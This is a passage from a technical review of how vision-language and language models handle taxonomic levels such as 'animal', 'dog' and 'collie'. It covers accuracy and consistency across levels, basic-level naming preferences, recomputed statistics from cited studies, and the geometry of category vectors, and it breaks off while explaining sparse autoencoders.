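Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy at every level, but the levels aren't equally hard. The plant taxonomy has 4,271 species, so the three most similar wrong answers are usually close relatives of the right one. The top level has only five groups, so the wrong options include three of the other four, however different they look.

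Tan and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B a separate yes-or-no question about each of the four options, and counted its answer as correct only if it said yes to the right option and no to the rest. Accuracy on bird species fell from 66% to 52%. Without seeing the alternatives, the model had to decide how close a match had to be to count as a yes, and that threshold may differ between "bird" and "albatross".

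### Separate classifiers on one representation

Another approach trains a separate simple classifier for each level on a network's fixed representation. The broad classifier doesn't have to agree with the narrow one, so accuracy isn't guaranteed to be higher at the superordinate level. Tan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B for birds, from 13 orders down to 200 species, and for plants. The classifiers were more accurate than the model's own answers, even though they chose among all the categories at a level and the model chose among only four. Their accuracy on plant species was still only about 65%.

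The classifiers had an advantage because they trained on labeled pictures from the same collections used to test them. Tan and colleagues also reported the best test score each classifier reached during training, which slightly inflates the results. There were ten training pictures per plant species but an average of more than 8,500 for each of the five top-level groups, so higher accuracy at the top could come partly from having more examples of each category.

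Ashtiani and colleagues avoided that problem by having their two computer models of vision choose between two categories at every level, with 200 training pictures for each. But the categories looked more alike at each step down, from animals and cars to ducks and pigeons. Researchers can't easily avoid this without choosing unusual images, as Sofer and colleagues did, because taxonomies generally group similar things together.

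Separate classifiers can also show how deep in a network each level becomes readable, meaning that a simple classifier can recover it from the representation. A vision-language model of this kind has an image encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on the outputs of the encoder and projector and on the last layer of the language model. Accuracy was about the same at all three points for every level of both taxonomies, so all the levels were already readable in the encoder's output. These measurements do not show whether "animal" becomes readable in an earlier layer of the encoder than "dog" or "collie".

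For text, the researchers tested every layer of the language model. Given only the name of a plant species, classifiers trained on the deeper layers could recover almost all of its broader categories. This task may have been easier than it seems, because a scientific name such as *Panthera leo* begins with the genus. The researchers split the species so that the training and test sets shared the same broader categories, so a classifier could recognize a genus by its name. They also scored the whole path of categories at once, which doesn't show which level became readable first.

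### Matching pictures to names

Some vision-language models can sort pictures into categories without training on those categories, which researchers call zero-shot recognition. CLIP, for example, scores how well a picture matches a phrase such as "a photo of a leopard", and the phrase can name a category at any level.

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, an early test of recognition across levels, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added 820 broader classes from WordNet to the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They scored each broad class both by its own name, such as "feline", and by the best match among the specific classes under it, such as lion, tiger and leopard. The scores below are mean average precision, which approaches 100 when a model ranks every picture that belongs to a class above those that don't.

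| Model and training data | Specific classes | Broad classes, by their own names | Broad classes, by the best specific match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large), 400 million captioned images | 65.1 | 33.6 | 72.3 |
| OpenCLIP (largest), 2 billion captioned images | 68.3 | 32.7 | 74.9 |
| UniCL, 14 million captioned images | 35.8 | 20.1 | 47.6 |
| UniCL, labeled images from ImageNet21K | 26.3 | 38.2 | 41.2 |
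| UniCL, both sets | 37.8 | 35.2 | 51.6 |

When models matched pictures to names directly, those trained on captions did much worse on broad classes than on specific ones, even though a random ranking scores higher on broad classes because more of the pictures belong to them. Moving predictions up the tree guarantees the opposite result. The model trained on ImageNet21K, whose labels include many broad categories, did better on broad classes than on specific ones.

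Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the captions, since people seldom write "feline" under a picture of a leopard. The gap between a broad class's two scores tended to be wider when its name was rarer in captions than the names below it (a correlation of 0.43). Using specific names may also work better on ImageNet than in ordinary use, because every feline in ImageNet belongs to one of the listed classes, while a photograph from elsewhere could show one that isn't on the list.

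Xu and colleagues concluded that these models are best at "moderately fine-grained" concepts, but this doesn't establish a basic-level advantage. They defined levels by depth in WordNet, which, as in the experiment by Mehta and Bonner, doesn't correspond to a psychological level. Accuracy generally rose with depth, then dipped at the deepest level, 17. Level 15 includes categories as specific as "tiger shark", well below the basic level.

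### Accuracy by biological rank

Biology has a more regular set of levels than WordNet, although scientists rather than everyday speakers chose them. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on 100,000 photographs from ten groups of organisms. They asked for each rank in a separate open-ended question and compared the models with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The last column shows the models' average scores after the correction for guessing.

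| Rank | Average accuracy | Most common answer | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 0.725 | 0.500 | 0.45 |
| Class | 0.545 | 0.100 | 0.49 |
| Order | 0.541 | 0.111 | 0.48 |
| Family | 0.382 | 0.060 | 0.34 |
| Genus | 0.247 | 0.035 | 0.22 |
| Scientific name of the species | 0.123 | 0.001 | 0.12 |

Phylum has the highest raw accuracy mainly because half the photographs show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates. Three models scored lower than they would have by answering "Chordata" every time. After the correction, class scores slightly higher.

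That narrow lead is hard to interpret. The database that supplied the ranks now treats Squamata, the main group of reptiles, as a class instead of an order, so the order questions leave out 10,000 reptile photographs and the class questions presumably count the traditional answer, "Reptilia", as wrong. Different labels might increase the lead of class over order, but it still wouldn't be a basic-level advantage. Class matches the level people usually name for birds, but a dog's class is mammals, which is much broader than "dog". The questions also asked for scientific names, which few people use for everyday things.

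Question format affected accuracy more than taxonomic rank did. When Rayeed and colleagues asked for an organism's common name, the models averaged 3.9% accuracy on open-ended questions and 64.5% on multiple-choice questions with four options.

They also report that larger models improve mostly at coarse ranks, but their results don't establish this. Between the versions of InternVL3 with 8 billion and 38 billion weights, accuracy rose by 18.7 percentage points for class and 6.5 for scientific names. The relative improvement was larger for scientific names, at about half, compared with just over a third for class. In the Qwen3-VL family, the larger model was worse at class and better at scientific names.

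All of these models have openly available weights. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, a 2026 benchmark, also covers GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found that every model became less accurate as categories became finer, both on birds and on a broader collection of plants and animals.

### Consistency along a taxonomy

A model that answers a separate question at each level can give inconsistent answers, such as the right species but the wrong family. Tan and colleagues measured the share of pictures for which models got every level right. This share can never be higher than accuracy at the most specific level, and adding levels to the taxonomy cannot raise it. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy at the most specific level, then the share of pictures with every level correct.

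| Model | Plants, 6 levels | Birds, 4 levels | Artifacts, up to 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% / 36% | 87% / 82% | 86% / 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55% / 33% | 75% / 66% | 86% / 21% |
| BioCLIP 2, trained on pictures of organisms | 95% / 38% | 93% / 56% | 55% / 1% |
| OpenCLIP | 28% / 0.2% | 80% / 4% | 84% / 9% |

BioCLIP 2 chose the right plant species for 95% of the pictures but chose the right category at every level for only 38%. Looking up the broader categories from its species answers would have made at least 95% correct at every level. For a model like this, working out the broad category from the specific answer is more accurate than asking for it directly.

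Lucky guesses account for some of the apparent contradictions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right plant species from four options 42% of the time. If it picked at random whenever it didn't recognize the species, nearly half of its correct answers were guesses. A model that guesses the species correctly and then gets the family wrong hasn't failed to connect the two, because it didn't recognize the species.

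The results for artifacts come closest to a basic-level advantage. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time at the most specific level but only 70% on average across all levels, so it did worse on the broader categories. For ImageNet animals it did better on the broader categories, with 86% at the most specific level and 93% on average. Tan and colleagues describe the most specific ImageNet classes as generally basic-level, which seems more plausible for artifacts than for animals, since the animals include more than a hundred breeds of dog.

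But Tan and colleagues point out that many of the broad artifact categories are vague, and that the photographs often contain several objects, so a question about a broad category could apply to more than one of them. Like Xu and colleagues and Rayeed and colleagues, they did not establish the basic level by asking people to name the pictures, so none of the three studies identifies a peak at the basic level specifically.

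### Is the language model the bottleneck?

Tan and colleagues attribute the inconsistency in open vision-language models to the language model. Their classifiers could predict every level from the image representation, so the visual information was available. They then replaced each picture with the name of its most specific category and asked the same questions in text. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the whole path right for only 64% of plants, even though the prompt named the species. Across five taxonomies, models were usually more consistent on pictures where they were more consistent on text, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 for the open models.

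This shows that gaps in the language model's answers contribute to the problem, but not that they are the main cause. Five taxonomies are too few to establish a reliable correlation, and vague categories in a taxonomy would lower both scores. GPT-4o also shows a correlation of 0.80, but Tan and colleagues doubt that its language model is the bottleneck, because it got about 97% of plant paths right in text. Even GPT-4o scored only 42% on artifacts in text, which suggests that the taxonomy is at least part of the problem there.

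Better text answers also brought only limited improvement with pictures. The figures below compare results for only the plants whose species the model identified correctly from the picture with results on the text test, in which the model is told the species.

| Model | Whole path correct, from the picture | Whole path correct, from the species name |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 88% |
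| GPT-4o | 56% | 97% |

The gap between scores with text and scores with pictures grows as the text scores improve. Lucky guesses can't explain this, since more accurate models should make fewer of them. In the most direct test, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the plant taxonomy using text alone. Its score rose from 64% to 88% in text but only from 18% to 22% with pictures. They interpret this as support for the idea that the language model's knowledge is the bottleneck, but if it were the main obstacle, the score with pictures should have risen much more.

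*MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap, in which models often had information about what a class looks like but failed to detect those attributes in the image. Three models classified pictures by answering a series of questions that narrowed down the options. The questions were mostly about visible attributes, so the question trees are not taxonomies. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, this method was less accurate than asking for the class directly, partly because an early wrong answer permanently ruled out the right class. When the models were given the name of the class instead of the picture, their accuracy on the individual questions was 9.5 to 13.8 percentage points higher.

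Changing the prompt did little to fix the inconsistency. Tan and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to identify the species first and then reason up the taxonomy, but its score on plants did not improve. The prompt also required a single-letter answer, which left no room to write out the steps. Training seems to help more. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) describes VL-Taxon, a model that was more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B at most levels of the plant and bird taxonomies. It was also more consistent after controlling for accuracy on species, so the gain in consistency did not come only from recognizing more species.

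## Which level vision-language models use when they name things

A model that reliably picks "collie" from a list may still answer "dog" when it has no list. People show the strongest basic-level advantage in this kind of free naming. Vision-language models also answer in words, so researchers can test whether they favor the basic level by showing them a picture, asking what it is and noting the level of the answer.

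### Giving a classifier everyday names

Older image classifiers had no naming habits of their own. They gave whatever labels their engineers had trained them on, such as "grampus griseus" for an animal that most people would call a dolphin. Ordonez, Deng and colleagues (2013), in *From Large Scale Image Categorization to Entry-Level Categories*, built the first models that predicted entry-level names for images. A longer version by Ordonez, Liu and colleagues, *Predicting Entry-Level Categories*, scores each possible name w for a specific category v as

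score(w) = φ(w) − λ × ψ(w, v)

Here φ(w) is the logarithm of how often the word w appears in a large collection of web text, and ψ(w, v) is the distance in WordNet from the specific category v up to w. The constant λ sets the penalty for generality, and the researchers tuned it on names that people gave. For a king penguin, the candidates include penguin, seabird, bird and animal. "Penguin" is the best choice because it is a common word and close to the specific category.

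To test the formula, the team asked eight people to name sample pictures from each of 500 ImageNet categories. At least three people agreed on a name for 447 of the categories. The formula gave the same name as people 37% of the time, and a second method, trained on a million captioned photographs, did so 33% of the time.

Some of the failures had nothing to do with level. People called a rhea an ostrich, which is a different bird, not a broader category that includes rheas. The formula turned "whinchat", a kind of bird, into "chat", probably because "chat" is a common word for conversation.

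Even so, the preference for common words helped a lot when the system had to name pictures. On ImageNet photographs, 27% of its first choices were words that people had used, compared with 4% for a classifier that gave only its most specific labels and 9% for one that moved up the tree to balance accuracy against specificity. This last kind of classifier can choose a label that is general enough to be safe but that nobody uses in conversation.

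### A direct test of two models

Vision-language models learn what to call things from human text, so they may pick up people's preference for basic-level names without a formula. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested this on two open models from 2024, Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion weights and Molmo with 7 billion. The researchers took 50 random photographs from each of the 565 categories in ecoset, 28,250 in all. They prompted the models to describe the main subject "in minimal words" and counted an answer as basic-level if it contained the ecoset label.

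They also tried an expert prompt, which told the model to name the kind of expert who would know about the object, claim to be one, and then describe the object. The table shows how often the answers contained the ecoset label.

| Pictures and prompt | Llama 3.2 Vision | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures, ordinary prompt | 60% | 52% |
| Biological categories, ordinary prompt | 64% | 55% |
| Non-biological categories, ordinary prompt | 58% | 51% |
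| All pictures, expert prompt | 54% | 49% |

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both models prefer the basic level, as people do. They also see two finer human patterns in the results: people use basic-level names less for non-biological things, and experts use them less than non-experts do.

### Problems with the scoring

Searching for one word can miss good answers. If the label is "sofa", neither the synonym "couch" nor a mistake such as "table" matches. Sawyer and colleagues nevertheless describe all of Llama's non-matching answers to the expert prompt as subordinate or superordinate. Rayeed and colleagues' biology benchmark had an extreme case of this problem. Some of its reference names were in Swedish, Danish or Norwegian, so the correct answer "moor frog" didn't match the reference answer "åkergroda".

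The search can also overcount basic-level names, because a subordinate name such as "passenger plane" can contain the basic-level name "plane". Sawyer and colleagues found a photograph labeled "banana" that shows a child in front of what looks like a banana tree. Any answer that mentioned the tree would count as a basic-level name for the child.

The choice of labels also makes a positive result more likely. Ecoset's labels were chosen to be common, concrete nouns, so a model that simply tends to use common nouns will often match them. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing labels by word frequency may have affected the results.

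The paper uses 50% as the lowest rate that would show a basic-level preference. If the scoring were perfect, a rate above 50% would mean that no other level was more common, but 50% is not the rate expected by chance. One table caption compares the results with random selection among three levels, which would give 33%, but a model chooses among thousands of words. The paper gives no separate rates for superordinate names, subordinate names, synonyms and errors. It also has no human answers for the same pictures. Both models score well below the 98% that students reached in the 1976 naming experiment, but that experiment used simpler material.

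The wording of the prompt also matters. When the prompt didn't ask for minimal words, the models often wrote long descriptions that used several names for the same object, and Sawyer and colleagues saw no clear preference in those descriptions. A request for brevity encourages short words, and basic-level names tend to be short.

### Recomputing the statistics

To compare two rates, Sawyer and colleagues used the standard test

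z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pictures, and p is the rate in both groups combined. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is conventionally significant. The published values are much larger than the ones that follow from the paper's own counts.

| Comparison | Llama, published | Llama, recomputed | Molmo, published | Molmo, recomputed |
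|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and non-biological, ordinary prompt | 38 | 7.0 | 30 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary and expert prompt | 77 | 14.0 | 17 | 7.3 |
| Biological and non-biological, expert prompt | 50 | 14.1 | 9 | −0.7 |

Most of the differences remain significant by this test, but Molmo shows no difference between biological and non-biological things under the expert prompt. The recomputed values use the paper's stated counts of 204 biological and 361 non-biological categories. The published percentages fit a split of 202 and 363 slightly better, but using that split doesn't change which comparisons are significant.

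Even the recomputed values are too high, because the test assumes that every picture is an independent trial. If a model always says "couch" where the label is "sofa", all 50 sofa pictures fail together and provide little more evidence than one. Correcting for this with 50 pictures per category means dividing z by √(1 + 49r), where r is the correlation between results for pictures in the same category. Sawyer and colleagues do not report r. If r were 0.2, z for the ordinary-prompt comparison of biological and non-biological things would fall to about 2.1 for Llama and 1.3 for Molmo, which is too weak to establish a difference in both models.

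It is also unclear whether people show the difference. Sawyer and colleagues cite the 1976 experiments for it, but the students in those experiments used basic-level names so consistently that any difference in their naming data would have to be very small.

The drop under the expert prompt is more likely to be real, because both conditions used the same pictures, but expertise may not be the cause. Answers were limited to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the role-play used some of them, so some answers may have ended before naming the object. In the paper's example, the answer introduces the model as a "Marinier" and then still calls the object an anchor. The prompt also gives the model no new knowledge about the picture, whereas the dog experts studied by Tanaka and Taylor knew more about dogs than other people did.

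When asked for a brief description, both models used the common noun from ecoset for more than half of the pictures. They used it somewhat less often when asked to play an expert. These results are consistent with a preference for basic-level names but don't show how strong that preference is.

A better scoring method would place each answer in a taxonomy. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring free-form answers by hierarchical precision and recall. Suppose the right answer is Norway spruce, and its path in the taxonomy is plant, tree, conifer, spruce, Norway spruce. The answer "conifer" has a precision of 3/3 because every step on its own path is correct, but a recall of 3/5 because it covers only three of the five steps. The answer "pine" has the same recall but a precision of 3/4, because its last step is wrong. Scoring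 precision and recall separately distinguishes a general answer from an incorrect one. The researchers also found that existing measures of text similarity capture these taxonomic relations poorly.

### Correct but general answers

In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about each picture and then name its main object. A language model, Llama3-72B, compared each answer with the picture's specific label and classed it as wrong, a refusal, generic, less specific, specific or more specific. For example, "dog" is generic for a samoyed, and "warbler" is less specific for a golden-winged warbler.

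Most of the answers were correct, but many were general. On photographs of cars and aircraft, where the labels identify particular models, almost 75% of the answers were generic. Compared with the ecoset result, this is stronger evidence that a model's ordinary answers tend to stay above the subordinate level. However, the generic class includes both "dog" and "animal", so it doesn't separate basic-level names from superordinate ones. The car labels also go down to the year of production, and most people would just say "car" too.

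*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, from the same year, offers indirect evidence about GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to give the most specific accurate label and to avoid "generic terms like 'dog', 'car', or 'bird'" when a more specific one is available. All three examples are basic-level names, so the researchers evidently expected such names to be a problem, but the instruction alone doesn't show how often GPT-4o would have used them.

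Caution could explain part of this tendency. A model that can't tell a samoyed from a husky can avoid a mistake by saying "dog". Angheben and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to be specific made its answers more specific but also more often wrong. However, caution can't explain why a model would say "dog" rather than "animal", which is even safer.

### Why "dog" is the easy word

Word frequency in the training text is the simplest explanation for why models stop at the basic level. A vision-language model learns which words people write with which pictures, and people write "dog" much more often than "dalmatian". Angheben and colleagues suspect that this is why their model gives general answers. Xu and colleagues gave the same reason for their models' trouble with broad names such as "feline". Low frequency can therefore make models worse at using names both above and below the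 basic level.

This leaves open why the people who wrote the captions chose the words they did. One explanation comes from pragmatics, the study of how people use language to get a message across. *Animal, dog, or dalmatian?* (Graf, Degen and colleagues, 2016) proposes that speakers weigh how informative a word is against the effort of using it. In the study, 28 pairs of people played an online game in which both players saw the same three pictures. The speaker knew which one was the target and typed messages to help the listener pick it.

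When the target was a dalmatian, speakers usually typed the subordinate name if another picture showed a greyhound, and mostly typed "dog" if there was no other dog. They seldom used superordinate names, even when the other two pictures were so different that "animal" would have been enough to identify the target. They also used long subordinate names less often than short ones, so they typed "dog" more often for a chihuahua than for a pug.

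In the model by Graf and colleagues, the probability that a speaker chooses a name is proportional to

L^λ × e^(−cost)

where L is the chance that a listener who takes the name literally picks the right picture, and λ is how much the speaker cares about being understood. The cost is higher for long and rare words. To see how this works, suppose that λ is 3 and that e^(−cost) is 1 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.2 for "dalmatian". These numbers are invented, and each word here either fits a picture or doesn't.

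If the other two pictures show dogs, a listener who hears "dog" has a one-third chance of picking the dalmatian. The weight of "dog" is then (1/3)³ × 1, or about 0.04. A listener who hears "dalmatian" is certain to pick the right picture, so the weight of "dalmatian" is 1 × 0.2, about five times as much. The table gives the resulting probabilities for four sets of pictures.

| The other two pictures | "Animal" | "Dog" | "Dalmatian" |
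|---|---|---|---|
| Two other dogs | 7% | 14% | 78% |
| A greyhound and a squirrel | 5% | 36% | 58% |
| A squirrel and an elephant | 2% | 82% | 16% |
| A chair and a shirt | 29% | 59% | 12% |

The speaker has the same knowledge and vocabulary in every row, and only the contrast set changes. The last row also reproduces a flaw Graf and colleagues found in their own model, which predicted more superordinate names than people used.

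The full model replaces yes-or-no meanings with ratings of how typical each object is of a name. A panda scored 0.75 as a "bear" but 0.98 as a "panda bear", and speakers preferred the more specific name, another case of an entry level below the basic level. The model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.96 across the four kinds of context and at 0.79 for individual targets. However, Graf and colleagues fitted the model's weights to the same choices, so these figures show that it can describe the data but don't test whether it predicts new data. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) later extended the approach to descriptions that contain more detail than a listener seems to need.

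People also use basic-level names when a broader name would be enough. Frisson and Murphy give the example of a family that calls its only pet "the dog", although everyone would understand "the animal". A narrower name can imply something extra. Someone who says "my Jaguar is parked outside" may seem to be boasting, while "my car" is neutral.

Most captioned photographs resemble the cases without another dog. A person who posts a picture of a dalmatian usually doesn't need to distinguish it from a greyhound, so "dog" is enough. A model trained on many such captions can learn to write "dog" without taking into account what a reader needs to know. The ordinary text it learns from may also contain clues about a noun's level. Choe and Papafragou (2025) found that superordinate and basic-level nouns differ in how informative they are, and that this affects the contexts in which people use them.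 Adults who met an invented word in contexts typical of superordinate nouns were more likely to guess that it had a superordinate meaning.

Neither account fully explains the basic level in people. Graf and colleagues say their model leaves open why basic-level words are short and frequent. People may use "dog" often because it is a good category, and the word may have stayed short because they use it so often. For a model trained on human text, however, the statistics of that text could be enough to explain why it uses basic-level words.

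### A basic-level advantage from word associations

A simulation of human categorization supports the idea that language alone can favor basic-level names over broader ones. Wingfield, van Hoef and Connell (2024), in *A Linguistic–Sensorimotor Model of the Basic‐Level Advantage in Category Verification*, modeled the task in which people see a category name and then judge whether a picture belongs to that category. Their model has no taxonomy. One part is a network of 40,000 words, with shorter links between words that often occur near each other in film and television subtitles. The other places almost 40,000 concepts in a space according to how strongly people associate each with six senses and five kinds of bodily action.

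To simulate a trial, the researchers activate a category name such as "dog" and let the activity spread through both parts. They then activate the target, such as "Labrador", and the model's output counts as yes if the target's activity passes a threshold. "Labrador" passes more easily if activity from "dog" has already reached it. The table shows how well the model separated true pairs from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

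| Version of the model | First set, basic | First set, superordinate | Second set, basic | Second set, superordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Word associations only | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Senses and actions only | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Word associations alone gave a basic-level advantage on both sets, but senses and actions alone gave one only on the first. The researchers had tuned the full model on the first set and then fixed its settings, so the second set was the fairer test. The full model's advantage on the second set was 0.09, close to the average of 0.07 among people. *The effects of sensorimotor and linguistic information on the basic-level advantage* (van Hoef, Connell and Lynott, 2023) had already found that overlap in word associations and in senses and actions predicted people's performance better than taxonomic level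 did.

However, the simulation tested how accurately the model confirms a category, not which name it chooses freely. It also left out subordinate names, because the model receives the word "Labrador" in place of a picture and would only have to match the word with itself. The simulation can therefore explain an advantage of "dog" over "animal" but not over "Labrador".

### Other languages and changed contexts

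A preference that comes from text should vary with the language and the situation. The ecoset test used only English and showed one picture at a time, so we can't tell from it whether a model says "dog" out of fixed habit or because of what else is in view. The game by Graf and colleagues would distinguish these explanations. If a model is asked to identify a dalmatian beside a greyhound and still answers "dog", it is answering out of habit, without regard for what the listener needs to know.

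Tests of naming in other languages have been less direct. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) asked people and language models to produce subordinate examples of 187 basic-level categories in Italian. The results compare what people and models include in each category, but they can't show which level a model would choose because the task fixes the level in advance.

Color naming is a closer parallel, although it concerns color terms rather than levels of a taxonomy. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed well with people on typical colors but less on others. The models used 21 common color terms, while studies of people found 11 basic ones. They sometimes gave the same color different names on different objects, and they performed better in English and Chinese than in other languages. The language model's design also affected the names,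 independently of how the system processed the image. If object names behave the same way, a result based on English names for pictures of single objects may not carry over to other languages or more complex scenes.

*Everybody Likes to Sleep* (2025) compares the names that people give to pictures in 30 languages. Researchers could ask a model to name the same pictures in each language to test whether it uses the level that speakers of that language prefer or the one that English speakers prefer.

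### Names and internal knowledge

A model that answers "dog" may still have the information it needs to answer "samoyed". Angheben and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B name each picture 64 times, then used the true label to choose the best answer. The chosen answers were much more specific, and more often correct, than answers from a single try. But with that selection method, a model that guessed at random among a few plausible breeds would also benefit from 64 tries.

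Their training experiment is more convincing. For each picture, the method generates several answers, finds the most specific correct one, and rewards answers that reach that level. Training on birds alone made the model's answers about other kinds of things more specific without making them less correct. Pictures of birds can't teach a model the names of aircraft, so some of that knowledge must have been in the model already, and its general answers were partly a tendency that training could change.

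The words a model uses for pictures can also come from text alone. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026), small models applied general category words to pictures even though the researchers had removed those words from the image training. The language models inside them had already learned from text that a dog is an animal. Correctly labeling a picture "animal" is therefore not evidence that the network formed a visual category of animals, because it may have recognized a dog and relied on the language model to supply the word "animal".

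Measurements of internal activity also show that a model's answers can understate what its representations contain. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on finding an exact copy of a squiggle. The model chose correctly 41% of the time, while a simple classifier that read its internal activity was correct 64% of the time. The gap was about as large for shapes with familiar names, so the lack of a word doesn't explain it. The task has no taxonomy, so it doesn't test whether the same gap exists for names like "dog" and "collie".

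Names can also change those representations. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), researchers taught models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes, such as "Mary", "anchor" or a random string. Afterward, classifiers could identify the shapes more accurately from the models' internal activity. In a Qwen model, the improvement appeared in every layer. A name that appears constantly in captions, such as "dog", could therefore make its category more distinct inside a network, but counting how often a model answers "dog" can't show whether this has happened.

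## How general and specific concepts are stored inside networks

A model that usually answers "dog" may still represent animals, dogs and collies separately. Categories at one of these levels could have clearer or more stable representations than those above and below. Researchers have looked for taxonomies inside networks in two main ways. Some calculate a vector for each known category, and others train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find categories without a predefined list.

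### From animal to dog at a right angle

A language model turns the text so far into a vector and has a fixed vector for each word in its vocabulary. It scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of that word's vector and the text's vector. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) defines vectors for whole categories in the same space. Adding the animal vector to the text's vector should make animal words more likely, but it should not make "dog" more likely relative to "robin", because a vector that did so would partly represent mammals.

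For this to work, every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. Park and colleagues set the length of each category vector ℓ so that

ℓ · g(y) = |ℓ|² if the word y belongs to the category, and 0 if it does not

where |ℓ| is the length of the vector and g(y) is the vector for the word y after a rescaling step.

This leads to a prediction about taxonomies. All dog words are animal words, so the dog vector should have the same dot product with the animal vector as those words do, namely |animal|². The animal vector's dot product with itself is also |animal|². Subtracting one from the other gives

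animal · (dog − animal) = 0

The difference between the dog and animal vectors is therefore orthogonal, or at a right angle, to the animal vector. For example, if the animal vector is (2, 0), the dog vector could be (2, 1) and the cat vector (2, −1). The dog and cat vectors then have the same animal component and differ only in a direction that does not represent being an animal.

The researchers tested this on Gemma-2B, a small open model, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector ℓ from 70% of its words and checked it on the other 30%. The dot product of a word's vector with ℓ, divided by |ℓ|², should be 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words, and for nouns the averages were close to those values. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the average for the held-out members fell to about 0. The difference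 between a child category's vector and its parent's was also nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the log odds of animal words relative to plant words by an average of 5.1. The log odds of reptile words relative to mammal words hardly changed, averaging a shift of −0.06. But the averages fit the theory much better than the individual words do. The standard deviation was about 1.2 in both cases, so the odds between one reptile word and one mammal word could easily change by a factor of three.

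### Right angles without meaning

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same pattern appears almost everywhere. In its experiments, the pattern appeared for nonsense categories, such as one containing toaster, penguin, jelly and cactus, and for the word vectors of an untrained model. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another anyway. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors typically differs by only about 0.02 from 0, its value at a right angle. The rescaling step also pushes the word vectors toward right angles with one another.

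The critique's example uses six words whose vectors are all at right angles to one another. Suppose each vector has length 1, the first three words are "bleggs", and the first of those is a "lant". By the definition above, the blegg vector is the average of its three word vectors, so its squared length is 1/3. Its dot product with the lant vector is also 1/3. The difference between the lant and blegg vectors is therefore exactly orthogonal to the blegg vector, even though both categories are meaningless.

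Park and colleagues partly answer this objection with controls in their published paper. When they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, the cosines moved far from 0, as expected for unrelated vectors. If two vectors of equal length are at right angles, the step from the first to the second has a cosine of −0.71 with the first. So high dimensions alone don't explain the result.

Shuffled word vectors also produced orthogonality, as in the blegg example, because every word in a child category also belongs to its parent. The researchers therefore drew a separate random 70% of words for each category, so that many of a child's words were missing from its parent's sample. Orthogonality then disappeared with the shuffled vectors, which gave cosines of around −0.2, but remained with the real ones. A dog word's vector in the real model therefore contains the animal component even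 if the researchers did not use that word to estimate the animal vector. Orthogonality alone is not good evidence that the model's word vectors reflect the taxonomy, but this result combined with the test on held-out words is.

The rescaling works only for the final layer, so these results don't show how earlier layers represent categories. They also don't show that any level of category is special, because the equation makes the same prediction for animal and dog as for dog and collie.

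A simpler theory does rank the levels, with the broadest first. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur near each other more often in text. They assume that this tendency depends only on the number of steps between two words, and prove that the broadest contrast between branches of a regular tree is then the strongest, and that contrasts get weaker as they get finer.

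Nava and Wyart's example has seven words: organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish. In their fitted curve, the co-occurrence score falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step. This gives the contrast between plants and animals a strength of 2.7, compared with 1.8 for birds and fish. They found the same order in Gemma-2B's word vectors and in word2vec, an older method that derives word vectors from co-occurrence. A model may therefore arrange its categories in a tree simply because words co-occur that way, much as the Rumelhart network got its tree from shared properties. But a theory in which only distance matters can't produce a special middle level, so a model could still have such a level even though the theory works on average.

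### How a sparse autoencoder works

To calculate a category vector, a researcher first needs a list of the category's members. A sparse autoencoder needs no list. It is a second network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. It works in three steps:

1. The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score, based on how well the representation matches that feature's encoder weights.
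2. Most features are set to zero. A ReLU autoencoder keeps all the positive scores, and a penalty during training keeps the total activity low. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the k highest scores.
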